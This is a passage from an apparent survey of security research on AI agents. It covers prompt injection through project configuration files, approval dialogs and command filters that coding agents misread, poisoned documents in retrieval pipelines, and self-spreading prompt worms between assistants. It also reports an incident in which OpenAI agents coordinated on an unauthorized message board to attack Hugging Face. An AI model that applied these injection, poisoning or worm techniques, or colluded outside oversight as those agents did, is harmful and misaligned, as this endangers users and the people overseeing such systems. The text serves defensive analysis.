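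Later research found the problem in the companies' own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) describes attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in those repositories. The three vendors shipped similar default configurations, so customers who used them could be exposed to the same attacks. Anthropic needed several patches before the disclosure process ended.

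### Configuration files and plug-ins as carriers

A coding agent also takes settings from the project it is working on. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* lists the main kinds of settings file in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Instruction files contain standing guidance for the model. Hooks are commands that the agent runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. Other files list the external tools to start through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. All of these files can be in the project folder, so anyone who supplies the folder can supply them too.

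When a build pipeline uses an agent to review a pull request, it downloads the proposed version of the project. If the contributor has added an instruction file, the agent loads it with the authority of the project's owner before starting the review, so the contributor can give instructions to the agent reviewing their code.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested this and other attacks by running real pipelines in temporary GitHub repositories. They tried eleven attack scenarios on five pipelines that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack, and on GitHub each scenario had the same outcome in all five runs. Two of the configuration-file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

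Isbarov and colleagues note that the newest models increasingly resist instructions in pull request descriptions. This does not help against an instruction file, because the harness presents the file to the model as legitimate guidance.

The researchers used the providers' published configurations, except that they changed the event that starts Gemini's pipeline so that the pipeline would have access to secrets when an outsider opened a pull request. The Gemini results therefore apply only to projects that have made a similar choice. In September 2026 about 34,000 pipeline files on GitHub referred to the Anthropic, Google or OpenAI agents, but some of those projects don't run the agent for outsiders.

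The researchers also checked whether simulated tests would have found these flaws. They compared three existing benchmarks with real execution on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which actually worked.

| Benchmark | Real attacks it detected | Blocked routes it wrongly called successful | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
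| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the real results more often than AgentDojo, but only because they predicted that every route would fail and most did. The benchmarks missed attacks that depended on details of the pipeline. In one such attack, the standard component that downloads a project had saved the GitHub token in a local file. The simulated pipeline had no such file, so the attack appeared to fail even when the model did what the attacker wanted.

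Blocking one route for an attack can leave others open. After Codex began requiring users to review hooks before they run, Datadog Security Labs found that a project's MCP settings could still make Codex start a program of the attacker's choice. In Claude Code, the project could change which program ran when the agent called Git, the version-control software. Both attacks required the user to trust the project first, but neither needed a response from the model.

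### Approval dialogs that named the wrong file

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file somewhere else, so software that writes to the link changes that file. Attackers have abused such links for decades, and Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, found that all six coding assistants it tested were vulnerable. In Wiz's test, a malicious repository contained setup instructions and a link disguised as a settings file. When a user asked for help setting up the project, the assistant could follow the link and change a file outside the project, such as the one that controls who can log in to the computer.

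| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A request for approval that showed the link's name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A request for approval that showed the link's name | Fixed |
| Claude Code | A request for approval that showed the link's name | Report rejected, though newer versions warn the user |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the change | Fixed |
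| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the change | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged, no fix announced |

Cursor, Google and Amazon took about 12 to 14 weeks to release their fixes. Each fix covered only that company's product, so none of them protected users of Windsurf or Augment.

Anthropic rejected the report because the user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz countered that consent means little when the dialog shows a harmless file name but the edit changes a different file. Wiz has the better argument, since trusting a folder does not obviously mean letting it change files elsewhere on the computer.

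The two companies also disagree about the timing. Anthropic says it added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Perhaps the warning did not cover this case.

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified where the link led, but the dialog didn't show this. A more capable model would not have fixed the dialog. It could have refused the edit or told the user about the link, but the user's safety would then have depended on the model doing so every time.

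### Filters that misread commands

Many agents check whether a command is dangerous before they run it. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI got past these checks in every agent it examined except Continue, which uses several components to evaluate commands. The filters inspect the text of a command, but Bash, a widely used shell, rewrites that text before executing it. A command can therefore pass the filter and become destructive in the shell. Some agents break the command into parts before checking it, which helped but did not block all five classes of bypass.

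*BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat conference presentation, lists command-injection flaws in at least eleven products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's filter looked for commands in PowerShell, a shell used mainly on Windows, but PowerShell can also run code in ways that do not count as commands. As with Bash, the flaw arises because the filter and the shell interpret the same text differently. A vendor that corrected its Bash filter would still have to solve the problem separately for PowerShell.

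Attacks sometimes exploit features that users want, so vendors cannot always fix the flaw by removing the feature. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI coding editors by combining prompt injection with the editors' legitimate features. The products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline, and Marzouk said that several attack chains worked on every editor tested.

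These very high proportions do not show that most flaws in one agent exist in the others. Researchers have more reason to publicise a flaw that affects a whole industry than one that affects a single product.

### What changes when a product switches models

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, models differed widely in how well they resisted hidden instructions, so switching to a new model can make those instructions less likely to work. But the attack's path through the harness stays open, and an attacker can keep trying.

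Some flaws don't depend on the model. CraftedSignal (2026) describes GitSpawn, a set of eight vulnerabilities that Manifold Security found in seven coding agents: goose, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. All seven run Git to see which files in a project have changed. The project's own Git configuration can name a program for Git to run during this check, so a malicious project can choose what runs. The program runs with the user's permissions and outside the agent's sandbox, before the agent asks whether to trust the project.

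These products all had the flaw, although they use models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The harness routinely runs Git, so replacing the model does not fix the vulnerability. Vendors have to change how the harness calls Git, and some have released patches.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and argues more generally that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. GitSpawn fits this claim, because a model cannot detect a program that runs without it, however much safety training the model has had. The attack on Google's pipeline, by contrast, passed through both the model and a tool, so a defender could have stopped it at either point.

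### Isolating untrusted data

If a flaw comes from the design of the harness, a better design can remove it for every model. One way is to keep untrusted data away from anything that can act on it. For example, an agent that sorts issues could read them with a model that has no access to tools or keys. That model could return only a label from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "question", which ordinary software would then apply. Instructions hidden in an issue might still produce the wrong label, but they could not publish a key.

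This limits the agent to what a label can express, so it can't write a reply suited to the problem or search the code for the cause. Developers could restore some of these abilities by passing a written summary from the first model to a second one that has tools, but the summary could carry the hidden instructions too.

Another design sets the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Maria the latest sales figures. A model that has seen only this request plans two steps, fetching the figures and emailing them to Maria, and the harness blocks any others. Instructions planted in the sales document could not add a second recipient, though the document could still contain false figures. The design works badly when the right steps depend on what the agent reads. An agent asked to deal with the requests in an inbox cannot plan its work without opening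 the emails.

Pipelines could load instruction files only from the version of the project that its maintainers have approved. A pull request could then no longer change the instructions of the agent reviewing it, and the only drawback would be a delay before legitimate changes to those files took effect. Guan also recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of trying to block dangerous ones, so a review agent that never needs a shell should not have one.

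Stricter rules can also break existing systems. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the maximum severity score of 10 to flaws in Gemini CLI's rules for which folders to trust and which tools to allow. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded the folder's settings, which could let an attacker run code. Google's update requires someone to mark the folder as trusted first. According to Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, pipelines that relied on the old behaviour will not load project settings until owners update the pipelines. Owners who respond by trusting every contribution will bring the risk back.

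Asking a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback. Isbarov and colleagues point out that refusing approval prevents every attack in their study but also denies the contributor an automated review. Granting approval exposes the pipeline again, so the protection depends on how well the maintainer can spot the attack beforehand.

Isolation must also cover the files the harness itself reads. Hiding a project's text from a model that can use tools would not have stopped GitSpawn, because Git read the malicious setting directly.

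Even complete isolation does not make the model's answers reliable. Some attacks in *GitInject* aimed only to make the reviewing agent overlook a malicious code change, a mistake an agent can make even with no tools or keys. If the pipeline accepts the change based on the agent's review, the attacker's code enters the project.

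## Does a poisoned document work in a different retrieval pipeline?

A poisoned document often still works when a pipeline uses a different retriever, though less reliably. In one set of tests, documents made for one retriever reached its top ten results for 84.6% of questions, compared with an average of 64.7% for five other retrievers. Other changes to the pipeline can matter more. Splitting documents into short pieces and re-sorting the results cut one attack's success rate from 88% to 13%. Four pipelines built around the same language model adopted the same false claims at rates from 24% to 82%. But attackers who expect these obstacles can design documents that get past many of them.

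### Two conditions for success

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, name the two requirements for poisoning mentioned earlier. A planted text meets the retrieval condition if it is among the k passages the retriever returns for the target question, and the generation condition if the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Each of their planted texts has one part that resembles the question, to meet the retrieval condition, and another that states the false answer, to meet the generation condition.

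The researchers tested these texts on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with a knowledge base of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions, and the retriever returned five passages per question.

| Planted texts | Share that the retriever returned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A string optimised only to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
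| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false claim | 96% | 97% |

The false claim worked fairly well on its own because a text that answers a question, even wrongly, tends to resemble the question. One or two of the five texts could also be enough to change the answer.

The two conditions can be written as a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) · P(adopted | retrieved).

The last term is the chance that the model gives the false answer once the retriever returns the document. If a new pipeline retrieves a poisoned document for 80% of questions and the model gives the false answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 40% of questions.

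The 97% success rate is weak evidence of how well a single planted document would do. The attack planted five texts for a retriever that returned five passages, so those passages rarely included a competing answer. Success fell when the retriever returned more than five. Zou and colleagues also counted any response that contained the false answer as a success. When they checked the responses by hand, the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

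### From document to answer

Most pipelines have more than two stages. Suppose an attacker adds a page to a shop's help centre saying that customers have 90 days to return a product, when the real limit is 30. Each stage can stop the false claim:

1. **Chunking.** The pipeline splits the page into shorter passages, called chunks. If a boundary falls between the words about returns and the "90 days", no chunk both matches the question and contains the claim.
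2. **Embedding.** An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. A different model may place the same chunk further from the question.
3. **Ranking.** The retriever sorts the chunks by similarity to the question and keeps the top k. Genuine pages about returns may push the planted chunk out.
4. **Reranking.** A slower model reads the question together with each remaining chunk and sorts them again. It may drop a chunk that had a similar vector but does not clearly answer the question.
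5. **Generation.** The language model may trust the genuine pages or its own knowledge instead, or decline to answer.

The chance of success is then

P(success) = P(intact) · P(ranked) · P(kept) · P(adopted),

with each probability calculated only for documents that survived the previous stages. Embedding and ranking share one term because the embedding affects the outcome only through the ranking.

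### Changing the retriever

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured how well planted documents transfer between retrievers. With full access to the open retriever Contriever, Qian made one fluent document for each of 3,452 questions and added these documents to a knowledge base of 361,000 passages. Qian then put the same documents into pipelines with five other retrievers. The language model was Llama 2 7B, which is several generations old.

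| Retriever | Document in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (source) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five targets | 64.7% | 39.3% |

These figures can be used to check the two-part formula, but only after settling what the success rate counts. Qian's rate is the share of all target questions for which GPT-4 judged that the final answer endorsed the false claim, whether or not the pipeline had retrieved the document. It therefore already includes retrieval. For Contriever, the chance of adoption after retrieval is about 57.5 / 84.6, or 68%. If that chance stayed the same with a new retriever, the expected success rate would be

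0.68 × 64.7% ≈ 44%.

The measured average was 39.3%, so the estimate is nearly five points too high.

The 57.5% already includes retrieval, so using it as the adoption rate would count retrieval twice and predict 0.575 × 64.7%, or about 37%. That happens to be closer to the measured average, but the same calculation would give 49% for Contriever, where the true figure is 57.5%.

The estimate is probably too high because the language model reads only the top five passages, while the estimate uses the top ten. Contriever put the planted document in the top five for 76.8% of questions. The other retrievers may have ranked it in their top ten but below the five passages the model reads. This would fit the ratio of attack success to top-ten retrieval, which is between 60% and 62% for all five new retrievers. For another unseen retriever, multiplying the top-ten retrieval rate by 61% would give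 a better estimate than multiplying it by 68%.

Some of the measured success may not come from the false claims. When Qian planted documents that were optimised for retrieval but contained no false claims, GPT-4 still scored 21.3% of the answers as successes.

The size of the knowledge base also affects both factors. As Qian enlarged it from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the rate at which poisoned documents appeared in the top ten results fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the attack's success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. Success fell faster than retrieval, perhaps because the model also saw more relevant genuine passages. The largest tests used a sample of 1,500 questions.

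A poisoned document can fail even in the original pipeline if a user words the question differently from the attacker. Of Qian's successful attacks, 32.3% did not last through three rewordings of the question. In a sample of these failures, the most common reason was that the new wording changed which passages the retriever returned.

Poisoned texts that repeat the question seem to depend less on which retriever is used. Zou and colleagues made such texts without access to any retriever and had success rates of 95 to 97% on three retrievers, though two were versions of Contriever. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports that BGE-small, a vector retriever, always returned planted texts that contained only the question. A text that repeats the question will resemble it under almost any encoding, whereas a text optimised for one retriever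 may work on another only if the two represent text similarly.

### Chunking and reranking

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three published attacks (PoisonedRAG, RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG) and a new one of their own. They ran each in a simple pipeline and in one with chunking and reranking. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

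| Attack | Simple pipeline | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| Nie and colleagues' attack | 92.8% | 92.2% |

To measure the damage from chunking, the researchers divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity. A ratio of 1 means chunking did not reduce the similarity. With 128-character chunks (roughly 20 words), the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. With 512-character chunks, it was about 0.7, the level at which rerankers reliably kept a chunk.

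Nie and colleagues designed their own documents to survive chunking and reranking as well as retrieval. The attacker did not need to know the target's exact chunk size, but in the main tests had access to open models similar to the target's. The attack succeeded more than 88% of the time on all three sets of questions. The fuller pipeline stopped most of the old payloads, but not a version of the technique adapted to it.

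*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because chunk size hardly mattered in its tests. The tests covered all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two language models.

However, their chunks were 512 or 768 tokens long, which is several hundred words. A planted paragraph usually fits into one chunk of either size, so chunking rarely splits it. Nie and colleagues used chunks short enough to split a paragraph. The two results are compatible and suggest that chunking disrupts an attack mainly when the chunks are shorter than the planted text.

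Very short chunks do not defend against every attack. *Confundo* (2026) reports that larger chunks help some older attacks but slightly weaken its own.

Results for reranking also differ between studies. In Qian's tests, adding a reranker lowered attack success only from 57.5% to 46.8%. Nie and colleagues found much larger drops, but they added chunking and reranking together, so the reranker's share is unknown. The two studies also used different documents. Rerankers give higher scores to coherent passages that answer the question, and Qian's documents were short, fluent passages of this kind.

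### Keyword, vector and hybrid search

The retrievers discussed so far compare vectors. Keyword search instead ranks passages by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. Pereira and colleagues found keyword search the most vulnerable of their three retrievers. On average, attack success was about 7 percentage points lower with a vector retriever and about 14 points lower with a retriever that follows links between related documents. The advantage was larger for web-search questions than for questions that require combining several documents.

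Yet Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, found that adding keyword search to vector search stopped an attack completely. A hybrid retriever of this kind gives each document the score

α · v + (1 − α) · b,

where v is its vector similarity to the question and b its keyword score, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets how much the vectors count.

Thornton's attack works only if both of its documents reach the top five. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) examines another attack that depends on several weak documents being retrieved together. Needing more than one document makes these attacks fragile. If a pipeline had an independent 60% chance of retrieving each of two documents, it would retrieve both only 36% of the time.

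On a security forum with 67,941 documents, vector search retrieved both of Thornton's documents in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). Hybrid search never retrieved both in the 50 attacks at α values of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. These figures measure only retrieval, not whether answers changed. Finding none in 50 attacks is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The two studies differ because of how the researchers wrote the documents. Pereira and colleagues repeated the question's words in theirs, which keyword search matches. Thornton optimised documents for vector similarity and ignored keywords. Each type of search is weak against documents made for it, but a document must suit both types to rank well in a hybrid retriever.

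Suppose a genuine document scores 0.8 on vector similarity and 0.7 on keyword match, and α is 0.5. Its hybrid score is 0.75. A planted document that scores 0.95 on vector similarity but 0.1 on keyword match would outrank it under vector search, but its hybrid score is only 0.53. If the attacker instead writes a document that scores 0.9 on both, it outranks the genuine one under hybrid search too.

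Thornton then optimised documents for both signals. In the last column of the table, the documents must also stay hidden, meaning the pipeline returns them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

| Documents optimised for | Search | Number of attacks | Both retrieved | Retrieved and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Vector only | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Vectors | Hybrid, any of the three weights | 50 | 0% | 0% |
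| Both | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 25 | 100% | 20% |
| Both | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 25 | 100% | 36% |
| Both | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 25 | 100% | 44% |

The attack succeeded most often when keyword matching had the most weight, which fits Pereira and colleagues' finding about keyword search. Thornton still recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but in these tests an α of 0.7 blocked the original attack just as well, and the stronger attack succeeded less often.

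The last three rows probably overstate the danger. Thornton ran those attacks on a sample of 2,000 documents, so the planted ones had far fewer competitors than in the first test. The 38% and the 20 to 44% also measure different things, so they aren't comparable. On the stricter measure, hybrid search reduced the original attack from 3 successes in 50 to none, a difference that could easily be chance.

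In Qian's larger test, hybrid search lowered the attack's success rate only from 57.5% to 52.3%. Qian had not optimised the planted documents for keyword search, but started each one from the passage that already ranked first for the question, so it probably shared many of the question's words.

### Moving the attack to another knowledge base

Thornton also ran 25 attacks on a sample of Wikipedia articles, and none succeeded with any type of search. The pipeline retrieved both attack documents every time, but it also returned them for at least 92% of harmless questions, so they failed the test of staying hidden. That would not stop an attacker who does not mind being noticed, so the result does not show that a general knowledge base is safe or that hybrid search protected it.

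A third test used 156,777 documents from a security company and three questions about its products. Poisoned documents made for other knowledge bases never appeared in the search results, but those remade with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second for all three questions. Three questions are very few to generalize from. The subject matter and the embedding model also both changed, so the test can't show which of them kept the original poisoned documents out of the results.

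### The same documents in four designs

A document that reaches the language model still has to persuade it. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared four ways of using retrieved passages, all with GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions with one planted document each:

- The plain design gives the model ten passages and asks for an answer.
- The agentic design lets the model search repeatedly and choose when to stop.
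- The debate design gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies discuss their answers, and another copy writes the final one.
- The recursive design collects about 2,600 passages on the topic. The model writes code to inspect them and calls itself on smaller parts.

Korn planted two kinds of document. One only stated the false answer, while the other, a persuasive version, also resembled the question and described sources with the correct answer as outdated. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted document.

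| Design | Accuracy without an attack | Success of simple document | Success of persuasive document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

All four designs retrieved the persuasive document almost every time, so the differences in the last column come from adoption. The plain, agentic and debate designs retrieved the simple document for only about 61.5% of questions. The plain design adopted it 52.1% of the time when it was retrieved, counting all questions. Multiplying these two rates gives 32%, close to the 32.8% Korn measured, so the two-part formula works well within a single pipeline.

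Korn also split the persuasive document's advantage between content and retrieval. On questions where a design retrieved both documents, any difference in success must come from their content, and Korn attributed the rest of the gap to retrieval. In the plain design, the persuasive document succeeded 50.2 percentage points more often, of which 32.2 came from content and 18.0 from retrieval. In the agentic design, content accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points. A better retrieval filter alone would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

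The debate design was the only one where persuasive wording made no clear difference once the system had retrieved a false document. However, it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, and Korn's version differed from the original, so the result is weak evidence about debate in general.

It is not clear why the recursive design did best. It may reason better about conflicting passages, or one false document may have less influence among 2,600 than among ten. But its wider search found the simple document for 94.5% of questions, and across all questions, that document succeeded more often against the recursive design (18.7%) than against the agentic one (11.4%). The recursive design was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 11.0 for the agentic design and 6.4 for the plain one.

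Korn did not tailor the documents to any of the designs, so an attacker who knew which one a company used might do better. Like Korn, Zou and colleagues found that poisoned texts succeeded less often against an agent. Their texts succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions in the plain pipeline but on 72% against an agent that could search repeatedly. The 72% rate is still high, but they planted five texts per question instead of one.

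### Changing the language model

The choice of language model also affects adoption. Pereira and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 17 percentage points more often with gpt-oss 120B than with Llama 4 Scout, which more often declined to answer. Yet gpt-oss 120B was the most resistant to jailbreaks of the four models in the *ContextualJailbreak* study described earlier. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily make it less likely to adopt a false statement from a document.

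Thornton gave five models a context that already contained the planted documents, this time carrying harmful instructions. Success ranged from 7 of 15 scenarios (46.7%) for GPT-5.3 to 14 of 15 (93.3%) for a Llama 4 model. Llama 4 looks easily misled here but cautious in the other study, perhaps because the versions or the kinds of attack differed. How well a model resists one kind of planted document is therefore a weak guide to how well it resists another.

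### Can the stages be estimated separately?

It would save a lot of testing if defenders could measure each stage once and multiply the results for any new pipeline. Qian's figures suggest that this sometimes works. Hybrid search with a reranker lowered success from 57.5% to 41.5%, which is 72% of the original rate. Another defence, in which the model answers from each passage separately and the most common answer wins, lowered it to 38.2%, or 66%. If the two acted independently, together they would leave

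57.5% × 0.72 × 0.66 ≈ 27%.

Qian measured 25.6% when both were active.

In other pipelines, defences at different stages overlap. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. A retrieval defence contributed 0.435 to the study's performance measure when used alone, but only 0.148 when added to a generation defence, because it removed passages that the generation defence would have rejected anyway.

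The formula still holds, because each probability covers only the documents that survived the earlier stages. But a new retriever or filter changes which documents survive, and these may be easier or harder for the next stage to stop. Multiplying figures from different pipelines can give a first estimate, but a defender has to test the combined pipeline to find out how much protection it gives.

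## Can an attack spread from agent to agent by itself?

An attack can spread by itself if the agents that read it also copy it into something other agents will read. In simulated networks, one planted document reached 38 to 98% of the assistants on average, depending on the model. The spread continues only if each infected agent infects more than one other. Using a mixture of models can stop an attack that transfers poorly between them, but it offers little protection against one that works on all of them.

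### How an agent passes on an attack

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes how a self-spreading prompt could travel between two people whose assistants have no direct connection:

1. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report in which an attacker has hidden the payload.
2. The assistant saves the payload in its memory, a file that the harness loads again in later sessions.
3. Alice later asks for a handover note, and the assistant writes the payload into it.
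4. Bob's assistant reads the note and saves the payload in its own memory.

The attacker plants only the first document, and people then spread the payload by sharing files as usual. The spread stops if an assistant doesn't save the payload or leaves it out of what it writes. Assistants also summarise and reword text, which may preserve the attacker's goal but drop the instruction to pass it on.

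### Laboratory demonstrations

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated an early self-spreading attack in 2024, which they called Morris II after the Morris computer worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when drafting replies, so a malicious email could end up in outgoing mail. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that the researchers tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. The assistants were simplified, and the attack did not gain lasting control of them.

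*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, on a closed network. In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent tried to make another agent save the payload in its startup instructions, run a harmful command after restarting and pass the payload on. All three steps succeeded in 63% of trials. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

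The researchers also tested the attack on chains of up to five hops. It travelled 4.8 hops on average when agents recommended a malicious plug-in to one another, but only 3.0 when they had to write out the payload themselves. Each rewrite made the instructions vaguer and less authoritative.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests a harder case, in which the assistants could not message each other. It simulated 36 workflows of 3 to 12 people, each with an OpenClaw assistant, and planted one document carrying the payload in each workflow. The attack was developed on other workflows and not adjusted for these. To limit the damage to the payload when assistants reworded documents, the attack made them send their documents through a service run by the attacker, which added a fresh copy.

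| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Estimated chance of continuing at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for runs that ended while the attack was still spreading. The first column overstates how many assistants could infect others. On DeepSeek, 98% adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on.

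In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the attack reached 60 to 100% of the assistants. Assistants infected early on each spread the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. But more than half of all infected assistants spread it to none, and the fifth that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single widely read document caused 22 of 30 infections.

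These results do not measure transfer between models, because every assistant in a run used the same model and the researchers developed a separate attack for each model. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development jobs. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop.

### Cases outside these experiments

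Self-spreading prompts can also work in a commercial product. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, July 2026) showed that hidden instructions in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a user's draft and copy the instructions into it. The draft could then infect other documents, even without the original source document. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication, but Willison (2026) notes that no mitigation yet covered the full class of attack.

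OpenAI found self-spreading prompts while training its models to resist attacks. In one example, an email told an assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email, so the reply carried the same instructions. The attacking and vulnerable models were both based on GPT-5.4-mini in this case, and GPT-5.5 was used for both in another (CBINEWS, *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

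*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for ideas that were spreading on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found several attempts to spread ideas, but no evidence that any spread very successfully. In a local imitation of the site, the researchers' usual search method also failed to produce a prompt that spread. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the payload.

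METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents all came from one developer, so the case shows little about whether attacks spread across architectures.

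### When does an infection grow?

In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else can still catch the disease (*Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes*, 2026). An outbreak can grow if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

For agents, suppose each infected agent sends the payload to k others chosen at random. Let sⱼ be the share of agents that run model j, and let tᵢⱼ be the chance that a payload sent by an agent running model i infects an agent running model j. An infected agent running model i then causes, on average,

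Rᵢ = k · Σⱼ sⱼ · tᵢⱼ

new infections. With three contacts, one model and a 50% success rate,

R = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Now suppose that two models have equal shares, and that the payload succeeds 50% of the time within a model and 10% across models. Then

R = 3 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

By the tenth round, one initial infection leads to an average of about 58 new infections per round in the first network and 0.35 in the second. The second outbreak dies out after infecting an average of ten agents, including the one initially infected. The first outbreak can also die out by chance, with a probability of about 24% if each contact is independent.

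Both models have the same Rᵢ here, so the network's R is 0.9. When the Rᵢ values differ, R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries k · sⱼ · tᵢⱼ.

This is only an illustration. It leaves out differences between harnesses, changes to the payload and the growing number of contacts that are already infected. It also assumes that agents come into contact at random, but a company may run the same model on all its agents. An attack could then spread within the company as in the first case, even if the wider network is diverse. A few very widely read documents can have a similar effect.

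The number of contacts must also include every contact an agent makes while it is infected. Zhang and colleagues calculate 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per cycle for Minimax, but an infected agent can keep spreading the payload for many cycles. They project that 95 to 97% of a network of 40,000 agents would eventually be infected if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37 to 58% if they cleaned half. These projections assume all the agents run the same model with default settings. The researchers expect real spread to be slower because other messages would dilute the payload and people might intervene.

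Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts. If an encounter leads to infection with probability p, the spread tends to grow when each agent meets more than 1/p others. In their tests, agents that had saved the payload in the file defining their identity infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had saved it elsewhere. For the spread to grow, each agent would need to meet about two others in the first case and about six in the second.

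### Does a variety of models protect a network?

In the two-model example, using a mix of models brings R below 1, but small changes could push it back above. A fourth contact per agent would raise R from 0.9 to 1.2. With three contacts, R passes 1 once the success rate across models exceeds about 17%. Many of the ordinary jailbreaks and injected instructions described earlier transferred at higher rates than that, but they did not have to get the target to copy them, so a self-spreading prompt might transfer less often.

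One model's popularity can also remove the protection. Suppose agents pass on exact copies of a payload that works on 50% of agents running one model and 10% of the rest. If the vulnerable model runs 80% of the agents,

R = 3 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 1.26.

The threshold is a share of about 58%, so adding a few agents with a different model would not be enough.

A stronger objection is that attackers can look for a universal attack. If each compromised agent contacted three others, a payload that worked on only 34% of agents would have an R just above 1, whatever mixture of models they ran. An attacker facing a varied network could therefore choose a payload that worked on every model, even if it succeeded less often on the most vulnerable one.

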